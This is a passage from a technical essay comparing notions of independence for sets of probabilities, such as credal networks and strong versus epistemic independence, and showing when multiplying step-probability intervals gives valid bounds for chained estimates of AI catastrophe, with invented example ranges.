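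His remaining argument concerns *Bayesian networks*, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows, with a probability distribution for each variable given its parents (the variables whose arrows point to it). In his example, one arrow runs from smoking to lung cancer and another from lung cancer to a medical test result. The missing arrow between smoking and the test result means that smoking has no further bearing on the result once we know whether the person has cancer. If both arrows are reversed, the network expresses the same independence, but most people feel that its meaning has changed.

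A *credal network* is a Bayesian network with credal sets in place of the probability distributions. Under epistemic irrelevance, once a variable's parents are known, learning the values of other variables that are not downstream of it leaves its credal set unchanged. Reversing the arrows then changes the assumptions, which De Bock counts as an advantage. This is the weakest of his arguments, because people who care about the direction of an arrow usually have causes in mind, while irrelevance concerns only what someone would learn about one variable from another.

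### Separation in networks

The standard rule of *d-separation* uses the arrows of a Bayesian network to determine which variables are independent given which others. Cozman (2000), in *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures*, shows that this rule can fail for epistemic independence. He considers a chain of four variables, W → X → Y → Z, with a probability range for each link. By d-separation, W should make no difference to Z once X is known. But Cozman constructs a joint set that satisfies all the ranges and the independence conditions attached to the arrows, in which the lower probability of Z given X is 0.374 and rises to 0.380 when W is also known.

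The effect in this example is small, and the joint set is not the largest one that fits the network. Cozman did not determine whether the largest set has the same fault. He could not easily check, because the largest set for this chain of four binary variables has more than 6 million extreme points.

De Bock later proved that a modified rule, *AD-separation* (the A stands for "asymmetric"), does hold for the irrelevant natural extension of any credal network. AD-separation drops one of the conditions under which d-separation treats a path as blocked. In the smoking example, it still implies that, given cancer, smoking is irrelevant to the test result, but not that the test result is irrelevant to smoking. Losing such backward implications matters little to an analyst who reads a chain of steps forwards.

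De Bock also rejects the idea that a good concept of independence must obey all the rules that hold for precise probabilities. One of these rules, *contraction*, implies that if a variable is irrelevant to A, and irrelevant to B once A is known, then it is irrelevant to A and B together. This is reasonable when the beliefs about A and the beliefs about B given A determine the beliefs about the pair. With sets of distributions they may not, because the joint set can rule out some combinations of a distribution for A with a distribution for B.

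Another of Cozman's examples shows that revising one step's probability within an existing joint set can destroy epistemic independence. Two epistemically independent steps each have the range [0.4, 0.5], and an expert then reports that the second step's probability is exactly 0.4. Suppose the analyst changes that probability to 0.4 at each extreme point of the old joint set and leaves the first step's conditional probabilities alone. Learning that the first step occurred then gives the second a range of about 0.35 to 0.45, so the steps are no longer independent. The analyst should instead construct a new joint set from the new ranges. It contains only distributions that factorise, because the second step has a probability of exactly 0.4 whether or not the first occurs.

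These networks were also long criticized as hard to compute with, but more recent results have largely removed that objection for networks shaped like trees. *Epistemic Irrelevance in Credal Nets* (De Cooman, Hermans and colleagues, 2010) gives an exact method for updating beliefs about one variable in a tree, in time proportional to the number of variables. According to De Bock, the same problem is NP-hard under strong independence, so no fast method is known for large cases.

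### Intervals for events are not enough

Chrisman (1996), in *Independence with Lower and Upper Probabilities*, shows that bounds on the probabilities of joint events can fail to preserve independence. He considers two physically independent coins, each with a probability of heads between 1/4 and 3/4, and keeps only the lowest and highest probability of every joint event, such as "two heads" or "the coins match". After the first coin lands heads, the range for heads on the second widens from [1/4, 3/4] to [1/8, 7/8], because some distributions that satisfy all the bounds make the coins dependent. One of them gives heads-heads 7/16, heads-tails 1/16, tails-heads 5/16 and tails-tails 3/16, so the second coin lands heads with probability 7/8 when the first does.

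Chrisman proves that this is unavoidable for a large class of bounds, called *2-monotone*, which people often assume because they allow simple formulas. Write L for lower and U for upper probabilities. For 2-monotone bounds and an event B with L(B) above zero,

L(A | B) = L(A and B) / [L(A and B) + U(not A and B)].

Suppose that the bounds also multiply, so that L(A and B) = L(A) × L(B) and U(not A and B) = (1 − L(A)) × U(B). Then, if L(A) is neither 0 nor 1, learning B leaves the lower probability of A unchanged only when the probability of B is exact, meaning L(B) = U(B). If A is drawing a red ball from urn 2 and B is drawing a red ball from urn 1, the formula gives 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.56), or about 0.21, when it should give 0.30.

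Chrisman concluded that probability intervals are a poor way to represent a lack of knowledge, and he suggested that the problem might extend to convex sets in general. It does not extend that far, since both natural extensions are convex and keep the range for the second ball at [0.3, 0.7]. They can do this because a credal set may contain restrictions that no list of event probabilities can express. For example, "red has a probability of at least 0.3 after a red first ball" means that

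0.7 × P(red-red) ≥ 0.3 × P(red-white).

This compares two outcomes with different weights, while a bound on an event weights all the event's outcomes equally. The comparison corresponds to a bet at 30 cents on a red second ball that is called off if the first ball is white. An analyst who wants to preserve a judgement of irrelevance therefore has to record the conditional ranges, because a table of ranges for joint events will lose it.

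## Strong independence

An analyst may know that there is no physical link between two draws, but epistemic independence does not rule one out. Two steps are *strongly independent* when the joint credal set is the convex hull of all products of a distribution for one step with a distribution for the other. Every extreme point of this set factorises, whereas some extreme points of the natural extensions do not.

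Suppose that somebody draws one ball from each urn without looking, so that neither draw can affect the other. Urn 1 holds between 5 and 8 red balls and urn 2 holds between 3 and 7, which makes 20 possible combinations. For each combination, the probability of two red balls is the product of the two proportions of red, so its range is [0.15, 0.56], as under epistemic independence. The convex hull of the 20 joint distributions has only four extreme points, which Couso and colleagues obtain by combining the ends of the two ranges:

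| Red from urn 1 | Red from urn 2 | Red-red | Red-white | White-red | White-white | Same colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.62 |

The probability that the balls have the same colour therefore lies in [0.38, 0.62], compared with about [0.32, 0.68] under epistemic independence. Learning the colour of one ball leaves the range for the other unchanged, so strong independence implies epistemic independence. The joint set is also much simpler, with 64 extreme points for six steps, while the irrelevant natural extension has 2⁶³.

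### Four assumptions

Couso and colleagues consider strong independence appropriate under four assumptions:

1. Each outcome comes from a random process with one true distribution, which may be unknown.
2. The true distribution for each step lies in that step's credal set.
3. The two random processes are stochastically independent.
4. Nobody knows of a link between the two true distributions that would rule out some of their combinations.

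The urns meet all four. Each has a definite proportion of red balls, the ranges come from a count, the draws are unconnected, and nobody knows how the contents of one urn relate to the contents of the other. If somebody knew, for example, that urn 1 could not have a high proportion of red balls while urn 2 had a low one, some of the 20 combinations would be ruled out, and only the weaker property called independence in the selection would remain. Ranges are *separately specified* when any value in one may go with any value in the other. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (da Rocha, Cozman and de Campos, 2012) applies this term to the conditional credal sets in a network.

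Knowing the causes often supports the assumption that the processes are independent. The storm and the hospital generator satisfy it if the generator has some fixed failure rate that storms do not affect, but not if a storm can flood the generator room. The first assumption is already a problem for a step such as "alignment turns out to be hard", because nothing corresponds to the proportion of red balls.

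### One name for two concepts

Authors use "strong independence" to mean different things. Cozman applies it whenever every extreme point of the joint set factorises, even if the set leaves out some of the products. Couso and colleagues call this independence in the selection. Cozman calls the hull of all the products the *strong extension*. De Campos and Moral use numbers instead of names in *Independence Concepts for Convex Sets of Probabilities* (2013, first presented in 1995).

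| What the joint set must satisfy | Couso and colleagues | Cozman | De Campos and Moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member factorises | (no name) | Strict independence | Type 1 |
| Every extreme point factorises | Independence in the selection | Strong independence | Type 2 |
| It is the hull of all products | Strong independence | Strong extension | Type 3 |

Type numbers, like names, differ between sources. Walley's "type-1 product" is the hull of all products, which De Campos and Moral call type 3. Anyone who borrows a theorem about strong independence should check which definition it uses.

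### The conflict with convexity

A convex hull contains mixtures, and mixtures of independent distributions are usually dependent. Cozman credits the philosopher Richard Jeffrey with the earlier example, which mixes two distributions in equal parts. Two events are independent under both distributions, and each event has probability 1/3 under one and 2/3 under the other. Under the mixture, each event has probability 1/2, but their joint probability is 5/18 instead of the 1/4 that independence requires.

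The gap of 1/36 follows from a general formula. Suppose A and B are independent under two distributions, with probabilities a₁ and b₁ under one and a₂ and b₂ under the other. Under a mixture that gives weight w to the first distribution,

P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) = w(1 − w)(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂).

In Jeffrey's example, the gap between P(A and B) and P(A)P(B) is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/36. It arises because the occurrence of A is evidence for the distribution that makes A more probable, which also makes B more probable. For the urns, the largest gap in the strongly independent set is 0.03, compared with 0.07 for the distribution in 59ths, which epistemic independence allows.

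The formula gives zero only if the two distributions agree about A or agree about B. De Campos and Moral prove that if every member of a convex joint set factorises, at least one of the two marginal sets contains only one distribution. The proof is short for steps that either occur or do not. Suppose two members of the set disagree about step 1. They must then agree about step 2, say on probability b. Any member that gave step 2 a different probability would have to agree with both of them about step 1, which is impossible because they disagree with each other. So step 2 has probability b throughout the set.

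De Campos and Moral describe two ways to resolve the conflict between convexity and factorisation. Strict independence requires every member of the set to factorise and gives up convexity. The other approach keeps the set convex and requires only its extreme points to factorise. Levi pointed out in 1980 that including mixtures of these points does not change the lower and upper expected values. In *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures*, Cozman adds that people who agree on all these values should count as having equivalent beliefs.

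Neither requirement guarantees that the steps are uninformative about each other. De Campos and Moral give the example of a two-member set in which both steps are certain to occur under one member and certain not to occur under the other. Both members factorise, yet the outcome of one step reveals the outcome of the other. They therefore prefer the definition that includes all the products.

Someone who only wants a range for the probability of the catastrophe can therefore ignore the dispute about convexity. The difference between the set of products and its convex hull matters when someone uses the set to choose among three or more options.

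### Paying for irrelevant information

Suppose events A and B are independent and each has a probability in [1/3, 2/3]. Someone can take a ticket that pays $1 if B occurs or a ticket that pays $1 if B does not occur. They can also pay a small fee to learn whether A occurred, then take the first ticket if it did and the second if it did not. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argues that nobody should pay the fee, because A has no bearing on B.

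If the probabilities of A and B are a and b and the joint distribution factorises, the option with the fee is worth

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

dollars before the fee. This is a weighted average of b and 1 − b, the values of the two plain tickets, so it never exceeds the better of them. Under Jeffrey's mixture, however, each plain ticket is worth 50 cents and the option with the fee is worth 5/18 + 5/18 of a dollar, or about 56 cents. Levi's decision rule, *E-admissibility*, permits any option that has the highest expected value under at least one member of the credal set. Someone who follows it may pay up to 5 cents for the information if the set includes the mixture, but may pay nothing if the set contains only products.

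Cozman notes the irony that Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli used Levi's rule to argue against convexity, although Levi was the main defender of convex sets. Seidenfeld and colleagues later found axioms for choices among several options that lead to sets of distributions, which need not be convex. These axioms removed the main objection to strict independence, which was that it had no behavioural foundation. Cozman judges strict independence easier to justify than strong independence.

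De Bock and de Cooman (2021), in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, turn the refusal to pay into a general definition of irrelevance. Under E-admissibility, this kind of irrelevance holds exactly when every distribution in the set factorises, so it is symmetric, unlike epistemic irrelevance.

The result is more restrictive under *maximality*, a rule that rejects an option only if some single alternative has a higher expected value under every member of the set. De Bock and de Cooman prove that, under this rule, A can be irrelevant to B only if B has an exact probability, apart from trivial cases where A has probability zero or one throughout the set.

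A fair coin and urn 2 show why. A person can bet $1 on red, bet $1 on white, or pay a fee to let the coin choose between the two bets. The coin's option is worth 50 cents before the fee, whatever the urn contains. If the probability of red is 0.3, the bet on red is worth 30 cents and the bet on white 70 cents; if it is 0.7, these values are reversed. When the fee is less than 20 cents, neither plain bet is better than the coin's option under both distributions, so maximality does not rule out paying it. This happens even though the coin and the ball are independent under every distribution in the set.

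De Bock and de Cooman conclude from their theorems that anyone who accepts their general axioms for rational choice and Seidenfeld's principle has to use E-admissibility whenever they can think of a coin toss unrelated to the matter at hand. This conclusion is surprisingly strong, because almost anyone can think of such a coin toss.

At least one of the two authors is not convinced of the principle. If a person cannot rank two bets, it is unclear why they must consider a combination of the bets worse than one of them. In the urn example, the coin provides no information about the colour of the ball, but it protects against an unfavourable urn. Someone who follows the maxmin rule would pay up to 20 cents for this protection, since the lowest expected value of either plain bet is 30 cents. Seidenfeld's principle is therefore a poor test of independence for people who are willing to pay to hedge.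 It is more persuasive for those who use E-admissibility, and for them it supports strict independence.

### Justification without true probabilities

When no random process lies behind the steps, the case for strong independence is less clear. Couso, Moral and Walley disagreed about it in their 1999 paper. Walley expected epistemic irrelevance and epistemic independence to apply more often, because they have a simple meaning in terms of bets and require no assumptions about random processes. Couso and Moral thought that strong independence applies whenever causally unrelated physical procedures produce the two outcomes. All three accepted that nobody had yet found a behavioural justification for strong independence when there is no underlying stochastic independence. The abstract of their 2000 paper, *A survey of concepts of independence for imprecise probabilities*, lists strong and epistemic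 independence as the most frequently applicable concepts.

Couso and Moral's view fits how people usually think about chains, since "these steps have nothing to do with each other" is normally a claim about causes. But if the steps have no true distributions to multiply, it is not obvious how that claim leads to products of distributions.

In *Separation Properties*, Cozman tries to derive strong independence from epistemic independence. For two unconnected steps, his *strong Markov condition* requires that they be epistemically independent and stay so after any change in beliefs about one of them. This rules out cases like his earlier example, in which revising one step's probability within an existing joint set destroyed epistemic independence. Cozman proves that the condition holds exactly when every extreme point factorises, which is strong independence in his sense. The largest set that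 satisfies the condition for the given ranges is the hull of all products.

Moral and Cano developed a similar argument, but they incorporate new information by discarding the distributions that conflict with it. Cozman later objected that an analyst who builds a new joint set from the new ranges keeps epistemic independence anyway, and does not need strong independence to protect it. This objection seems serious for chained estimates, where the step ranges and the judgement of independence normally come first and the joint set is only a means of calculation.

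Cozman also proposes an argument from *exchangeability*, the judgement that the order of repeated observations does not matter. The argument assumes an endless series of draws from each urn, with the ball replaced each time, and that rearranging either series separately changes no probability. By an extension of de Finetti's theorem, each joint distribution for a pair of draws is then a mixture of products, one for each possible pair of long-run frequencies. If every extreme point of the credal set puts all its weight on one pair of frequencies, every extreme point factorises.

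This argument depends heavily on its last condition. Exchangeability alone would also allow an extreme point that puts half its weight on both frequencies being high and half on both being low, which makes the draws dependent. Cozman concedes that the need for additional series of observations makes the argument less appealing. The argument is even harder to apply to a catastrophe that can happen only once.

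da Rocha and colleagues offer a simpler motivation based on *mutual information*, which measures how much the outcome of one variable reveals about another. They collect all the joint distributions with the given marginals and zero mutual information, and then allow the convex hull of that set. But mutual information is zero exactly when a distribution factorises, so the argument amounts to starting with strict independence and adding the mixtures. It does not explain why a person without true probabilities in mind should want factorisation in the first place.

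Strong independence is nonetheless the most commonly used concept, according to da Rocha and colleagues, presumably because it generalises ordinary independence in such an obvious way. Cozman attributes its popularity to a wish to keep both stochastic independence and convexity. The four assumptions remain its best justification. An analyst who cannot defend them has little reason, other than easier calculation, to prefer it to epistemic independence.

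### Five concepts compared

Couso and colleagues compare five concepts by the probability that the two balls have the same colour. Under one of them, *random set independence*, two independent random processes each select a set of possible outcomes, and then an unknown procedure, which may link the two choices, picks an outcome from each set. In the urn example, the balls of unknown colour stay unpainted until after two independent draws. Somebody then paints any unpainted ball that was drawn, and may paint two such balls the same colour.

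The last column gives a joint distribution that reaches the upper limit, with the outcomes in the order red-red, red-white, white-red, white-white.

| Concept | Same colour | Distribution at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown interaction | 0.00 to 1.00 | (0.50, 0, 0, 0.50) |
| Random set independence | 0.21 to 0.79 | (0.56, 0.15, 0.06, 0.23) |
| Epistemic irrelevance of the first draw to the second | 0.30 to 0.70 | (0.56, 0.24, 0.06, 0.14) |
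| Epistemic independence | 0.32 to 0.68 | (28/59, 12/59, 7/59, 12/59) |
| Strong independence | 0.38 to 0.62 | (0.56, 0.24, 0.14, 0.06) |

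## When step intervals may be multiplied

The concepts of independence give different limits for the probability that two balls have the same colour, but most of these differences disappear for the probability that every step occurs, which is all a chained estimate needs. Multiplying the lower ends of the step ranges together and the upper ends together gives the correct limits under epistemic irrelevance, epistemic independence and strong independence. If the ranges are conditional on the earlier steps, the products are valid bounds without any assumption of independence.

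### Independent steps

Take two steps A and B with ranges [l₁, u₁] and [l₂, u₂], and use the largest joint set that each concept permits.

1. Under forward irrelevance, every member of the joint set satisfies P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). P(A) lies in [l₁, u₁], and P(B | A) lies in [l₂, u₂] because learning that A occurred leaves the range for B unchanged. The probability of both steps therefore lies between l₁l₂ and u₁u₂.
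2. The strongly independent set contains a distribution under which A and B are stochastically independent with probabilities l₁ and l₂, and another with probabilities u₁ and u₂. These two distributions reach the limits.
3. Strong independence implies epistemic independence, which implies forward irrelevance, so the irrelevant natural extension contains the other two sets. All three sets therefore reach both limits, and none goes beyond them.

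With more than two steps, the chain rule supplies one factor per step and the argument is the same.

The proof also covers any other event that names one outcome for each step. For example, the probability of drawing a white ball from urn 1 and a red ball from urn 2 is between 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Couso and colleagues note that random set independence gives the same limits for such events. An analyst who wants only the probability of the whole chain therefore doesn't need to choose among these four concepts. The choice matters only if unknown interaction is also a candidate, or if the analyst knows something that rules out some combinations of step probabilities.

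### Conditional step intervals

For n steps S₁ to Sₙ, the chain rule is

P(all steps) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁).

If each factor lies in its conditional step interval [lᵢ, uᵢ], the product lies between l₁ × … × lₙ and u₁ × … × uₙ. This holds for every joint distribution that respects the intervals, however strongly the steps depend on each other. The product interval is therefore an *outer bound*, which may be wider than necessary but contains the true value if every step interval is correct.

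The bound is exact if the ranges are separately specified, because the joint set then contains one distribution with every conditional probability at its lower end and another with every one at its upper end. If a high value for one step rules out a high value for another, no distribution reaches the upper limit.

The chain rule also explains the result for independent steps. Epistemic irrelevance allows an analyst to use a step's unconditional range as its conditional range, which is the only property of irrelevance required for the multiplication.

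Miranda and Zaffalon (2016), in *Conformity and independence with coherent lower previsions*, study the *marginal extension*, the largest joint set that fits a credal set for the first step and a conditional credal set for each of its outcomes. With single distributions, it reduces to the law of total probability. They find that when the lower probability of the first step is zero, conditioning the joint set on that step under their cautious updating rule gives the second step the range [0, 1], whatever range the analyst started with. The product bound still holds, so ranges of [0, 0.2] and [0.3, 0.7] give the chain a probability of at most 0.14. But the analyst should keep a record of the conditional range, since this rule cannot recover it from the joint set.

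The following six conditional ranges are invented for illustration. Their midpoints equal Carlsmith's six percentages, but he did not propose the ranges.

| Step | Range given the earlier steps | Product of lower ends so far | Product of upper ends so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.5, 0.8] | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | [0.7, 0.9] | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| 3 | [0.2, 0.6] | 0.070 | 0.43 |
| 4 | [0.5, 0.8] | 0.035 | 0.35 |
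| 5 | [0.2, 0.6] | 0.0070 | 0.21 |
| 6 | [0.9, 1] | 0.0063 | 0.21 |

The probability of the catastrophe lies between about 0.6 and 21 percent. If the ranges are separately specified, no narrower interval is justified.

The upper limit is about 33 times the lower one. This factor is the product of each step's ratio of upper to lower end, so steps 3 and 5, with ratios of 3 each, account for a factor of 9. If research fixed both probabilities at 0.4, the range would shrink to between 2.5 and 9.2 percent. Fixing step 6 instead would barely change the original range, although people would find it easiest to agree on that step.

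The midpoint of the final range is not a good summary of it. That midpoint is 10.7 percent, but the midpoints of the six ranges multiply to 5.1 percent, and the ranges give no reason to prefer either figure.

### Unconditional step intervals

The same multiplication can give a range that is too narrow at both ends if the six ranges are unconditional and nothing is known about how the steps are related. The Boole-Fréchet bounds on the probability that all six steps occur are then 0 and 60 percent. The probability is 60 percent if steps 3 and 5 each have a probability of 0.6 and always occur together, and the other four steps always occur when they do. It is 0 if steps 3 and 5 never occur together. The product range of 0.6 to 21 percent excludes both values.

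An analyst can check which kind of range they have for a step by imagining that all the earlier steps have happened. If they would still give the same range, they can use it in the product. If not, they should use the range they would give in that situation. This is easier than judging how all six steps are related, because it takes only one judgement per step.

### Events other than the whole chain

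The concepts do not agree on every event that a risk analyst might care about. Suppose a laboratory has two safeguards, each of which fails with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 (these numbers are also invented). The laboratory might want to know how often exactly one safeguard fails, because it can survive such a failure and treat it as a warning.

| Concept | Both fail | At least one fails | Exactly one fails |
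|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown interaction | 0 to 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 0 to 0.60 |
| Epistemic irrelevance of the first to the second | 0.01 to 0.09 | 0.19 to 0.51 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
| Epistemic independence | 0.01 to 0.09 | 0.19 to 0.51 | 0.175 to 0.45 |
| Strong independence | 0.01 to 0.09 | 0.19 to 0.51 | 0.18 to 0.42 |

The last three rows give the same result for "at least one fails" because its opposite, "both hold", involves only one outcome for each safeguard. They give different results for "exactly one fails" because this event combines two cases, and the second safeguard fails in one and holds in the other. Under epistemic irrelevance, the second safeguard might fail 10 percent of the time after the first has failed and 30 percent of the time after the first has held. If the first fails 30 percent of the time, exactly one fails with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48. Strong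 independence gives a lower maximum because at each extreme point of its joint set, the second safeguard has the same failure rate in both cases.

*On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) gives a similar example with two coins, each with a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.5. The lower probability that the coins match is 1/2 under strong independence and 5/11 under epistemic independence.

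### Evidence from earlier and later steps

Mauá and colleagues also consider a chain of variables in which each one affects the next, with a credal set for every transition. They prove that strong independence and epistemic irrelevance give the same lower and upper expected values for questions about the last variable, given evidence about earlier ones. This still holds if nobody can observe the variables directly and the evidence consists of an imperfect reading of each.

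The proof works backwards from the last variable. At each link, the transition probabilities that minimise the expected value depend only on the current state. Epistemic irrelevance would also let them depend on earlier states, but this does not lower the minimum. The fast algorithm for epistemic irrelevance therefore also gives the answer under strong independence.

The agreement can fail when the question is not about the last variable. In one of their examples, a hidden state produces a reading and then changes into a second hidden state, which produces another reading. Someone sees only the later reading and wants the probability that the earlier one had a certain value. The lower probability is 4/7, or 0.57, under strong independence, and 13/28, or 0.46, under epistemic irrelevance. The chance of the later reading is given as a range, and under epistemic irrelevance its value within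 that range may depend on the earlier reading.

de Cooman and colleagues likewise found that the two concepts agree when evidence comes before the variable in question and may differ when it comes after. The safeguards show how large the difference can be. If the second safeguard has failed, the probability that the first had also failed is still between 0.1 and 0.3 under strong independence. Under forward irrelevance alone, it lies anywhere between 0.04 and 0.56.

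Reversing a chain can also make it impossible to specify its probabilities separately. According to *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (Škulj, 2025), a set of initial distributions and a set of transition probabilities usually cannot describe the reversed chain, even under strong independence. Each backward probability depends on the initial distribution and the forward transitions, so the backward probabilities are linked to one another.

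Suppose that step 1 has a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. Step 2 has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 if step 1 occurred, and exactly 0.1 if it did not. The probability that step 2 occurs without step 1 is then between 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Described backwards, the same joint set gives step 2 a probability between 0.20 and 0.58. Given step 2, the probability that step 1 did not occur is between 0.034 and 0.25. Multiplying these two ranges gives 0.007 to 0.145. This is a valid outer bound, but it is more than four times as wide as the exact range because the largest value in each backward range occurs with the smallest value in the other.

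### Repeated steps

A chain of steps may also contain loops, as when one crisis ends without catastrophe and another follows. An *imprecise Markov chain* describes such a process with a set of possible transition probabilities for each state. One version assumes that these probabilities are unknown but constant. Another lets them change at every step and depend on the whole history, as epistemic irrelevance permits. A third defines the chain in terms of betting, without reference to a set of processes.

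Krak, T'Joens and De Bock (2019) proved in *Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* that all three versions give the same lower and upper probability of *ever* reaching a given state. Their proof requires the sets of transition probabilities to be closed, convex and specified separately for each state.

The following numbers, again invented, show how this extends the multiplication of steps. From a calm period, the world moves into a crisis with a probability c between 0.2 and 0.6, and otherwise becomes permanently safe. A crisis leads to catastrophe with a probability d between 0.1 and 0.3, and otherwise the calm returns. If h is the probability that a catastrophe ever happens, starting from calm, then

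h = c × (d + (1 − d) × h), so h = cd / (1 − c(1 − d)).

This gives a range of 2.4 to 31 percent, whereas multiplying the two steps once gives 2 to 18 percent. By the theorem, the range is the same whether c and d stay fixed or change between crises, as long as they remain inside their intervals.

Krak and colleagues caution that the versions can disagree about other events, such as being in a given state at a *particular* time. For example, suppose a lamp is initially off. At each tick, it turns on with some unknown probability x between 0 and 1 if it is off, and always turns off if it is on. If x never changes, the lamp is on after exactly two ticks with probability (1 − x) × x, which is at most 1/4. If x can change, it might be 0 at the first tick and 1 at the second, which makes the probability 1. An estimate of catastrophe "by 2070" may have this problem if its chain contains loops, unless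 the catastrophe is permanent. A permanent catastrophe has occurred by a given date exactly when the chain is in the catastrophe state at that date. In the crisis example, the probability of this never falls as c or d rises, so the limits are the same for fixed and changing probabilities.

### Approximation with belief functions

Exact calculations with credal sets are slow for many networks. In *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025) therefore tested a faster method on chains, where they could compare it with the exact answer. A *belief function* assigns some of the probability to single outcomes and leaves the rest uncommitted among several. For a step whose probability lies in [0.5, 0.8], it assigns 0.5 to "occurs" and 0.2 to "does not occur", and leaves 0.3 uncommitted.

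Sangalli and colleagues prove that, for a suitable choice of belief function, the resulting range always contains the exact one. Another belief function with the same step ranges failed to do this, giving a lower limit of 0.54 when the correct one was 0.52. The range from a suitable function is often too wide. In simulations with random ranges and two outcomes per variable, the intervals were on average 19 percent wider than the exact ones after one step and about 40 percent wider in long chains. With five outcomes per variable, they were about twice as wide.

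The two-step example with the exact probability of 0.1 shows where the extra width comes from. The correct lower probability of step 2 is 0.20, found by assigning the uncommitted 0.3 to the less favourable case, in which step 2 has a probability of 0.1. The belief-function method instead multiplies the lower probabilities of step 2 in the two cases, 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, which gives a lower limit of 0.179.

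This weakness does not affect the event that all steps occur. Once a step has failed, the probability of completing the chain is zero, and multiplying by zero gives the same result as choosing the less favourable case. The method therefore returns exactly the product of the lower ends, and a similar calculation gives the product of the upper ends. The simulations are a reason to avoid belief functions for more complicated questions about a chain, but they do not undermine the product of conditional ranges.

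### Rectangular sets and consistent plans

So far, separate specification has been an assumption about what the analyst knows. Decision theory gives a different reason to include every combination of step values. People who leave some out may make plans they later abandon.

Suppose someone treats the two urns as strongly independent and follows the maxmin rule. They own a ticket that pays $1 if the two balls have the same colour. Before the draws, the ticket's lowest expected value is 38 cents, so they would refuse an offer of 35 cents. Then they see the first ball. Whether it is red or white, the lowest probability that the second ball matches it is 0.30, so the ticket is now worth 30 cents to them. They would accept 35 cents in either case, and they could have known this in advance.

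*Dynamic consistency* rules out such reversals. It requires a person to prefer one plan to another now if they will prefer it whatever they learn next. In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) apply the maxmin rule to decisions made over time. They prove that, given their other axioms, a person is dynamically consistent exactly when they have a *rectangular* credal set and update every distribution in it by Bayes' rule.

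A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution that combines one member's probabilities for the next step with other members' conditional probabilities for what follows (Epstein and Schneider's "foreign" conditionals). The irrelevant natural extension for the urns is rectangular, and the ticket's value under it is 30 cents from the start. The strongly independent set is not rectangular, because under it the second urn's probability cannot depend on the colour of the first ball. Ellis, in *On Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Games*, notes that rectangularity also fails in several economic models whose credal sets have a product structure.

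Any choice of conditional ranges for the single steps generates exactly one rectangular set, which is the largest set with those ranges. For the six invented ranges above, the limits of 0.6 and 21 percent are exact in this set.

A rectangular set depends on the order in which information arrives. If the person saw the second ball first, they would need a different set to be consistent. This is a smaller problem for a chained estimate than for most decisions, because the steps in a chain usually have a natural order.

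### Implausible combinations

One objection is that some of the added combinations may be implausible or even impossible. Epstein and Schneider themselves give an example, a version of Ellsberg's urn. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red, between 15 and 45 are blue, and the rest are green. Somebody draws a ball and first reveals only whether it is green.

The probability that the ball is not green lies between 1/2 and 5/6. Given that it is not green, the probability that it is red lies between 2/5 and 2/3. Multiplying these ranges gives red a probability between 0.20 and 0.56, although the probability is known to be exactly 1/3. The result is too wide because the rectangular set omits the link between the two ranges. Each additional blue ball makes "not green" more probable and makes red less probable among the balls that are not green.

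The extra distributions also change decisions. With the original set, the maxmin rule again favours a bet on "not red" (lowest probability 2/3) over a bet on "not blue" (1/2). In the rectangular set, the lowest probability for "not red" falls to 4/9, so the rule favours "not blue" instead. Epstein and Schneider regard the original preference as intuitive and conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings.

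They defend rectangular sets elsewhere by distinguishing the set of probability laws that a person considers possible from the set that guides their choices, which may also reflect how the person plans ahead. A combination can then belong to the second set even if nobody believes it. This is a reasonable defence of a decision rule, but it does not help someone report how probable a catastrophe might be, because a reader who sees "0.6 to 21 percent" will take both ends as serious possibilities.

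Slides by Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), for *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describe constructing a rectangular set as "adding" new experts to a group. Suppose one expert gives two steps conditional probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.7. Their estimates for both steps together are 0.24 and 0.35. A rectangular set adds an imaginary expert who gives 0.8 and 0.7 and another who gives 0.5 and 0.3, which widens the range to between 0.15 and 0.56. If the real experts had good reasons for pairing their numbers as they did, using the wider range discards those reasons.

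Others have questioned whether the enlargement is worth its drawbacks. Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, warn that it can lead to a degenerate decision problem when a person also worries that all of their models are wrong. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that dynamic consistency concerns plans for contingencies, so only the contingencies the decision maker envisages matter. On this view, the owner of the urn ticket breaks no plan if they never expected to reconsider between the two draws.

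Most chained estimates of catastrophe are reports rather than plans for a sequence of bets, so dynamic consistency gives their authors little reason to include combinations they find implausible. But six separate ranges do not show which combinations those are. Without a further judgement about how the step probabilities are linked, the product of the six ranges is the narrowest range the author can defend.

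## A shared driver that has a probability

Step probabilities are often linked because one unknown quantity, a *shared driver*, affects several of them. If alignment turns out to be hard, for example, AI companies are more likely to release unsafe systems by mistake, and people are less likely to regain control of those systems afterwards. An analyst who has a probability for each value of the driver can work out how strongly it links the steps, and doesn't need the wide limits that apply when the interaction is unknown.

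### Multiply first, then average

Let z be a value of the driver and P(z) its probability. If the steps are independent given z, then

P(all steps) = Σ P(z) × P(step 1 | z) × … × P(step n | z),

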